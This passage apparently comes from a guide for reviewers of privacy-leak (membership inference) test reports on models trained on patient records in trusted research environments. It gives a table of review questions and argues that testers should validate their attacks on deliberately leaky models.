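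Such a report also gives no guarantee to any particular patient. In another of their examples, a company finds no significant leak across its training records and releases the model. One person then withdraws consent and asks the company to erase their data. The earlier test provides very little evidence about whether the model reveals that person, because its strength came from combining many records. If the company has deleted the original data, it can no longer compare models trained with and without the person's record.

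### Questions for a reviewer

A reviewer does not need to understand how an attack works to find the weak points in a report. These questions cover the most common ones:

| Question | What to look for in the answer |
|---|---|
| Which attack did the tester run? | The name of the attack, and whether it judges each record separately or applies one rule to everybody |
| Who were the non-members? | People from the same source as the training data, whose records the researchers never had |
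| What base rate does the report assume? | A realistic group of people that an attacker might test, with the number who were in the data |
| How many people did the attack identify with near certainty? | A count of people, with the number wrongly flagged at the same threshold |
| Could the result be chance? | A comparison with guessing, the number of records tested and the number of attempts, including earlier versions of the model |
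| How small a leak could the test have found? | A number of patients, not just "no significant risk" |
| What did the tester leave out? | Other attacks, missing attributes, stored records and comparisons with other versions of the model |

Few TREs could answer the question about small leaks today. Brännvall and colleagues argue that testers should validate their methods on cases with known outcomes, as makers of medical diagnostic tests do. A TRE could start by running its usual attack on a model it has built to be leaky, such as a decision tree with one patient in each leaf. SACRO-ML's worst-case attack, with its default inputs, would find nothing in such a tree. A reviewer who learned this would know not to rely on a pass from that attack alone.
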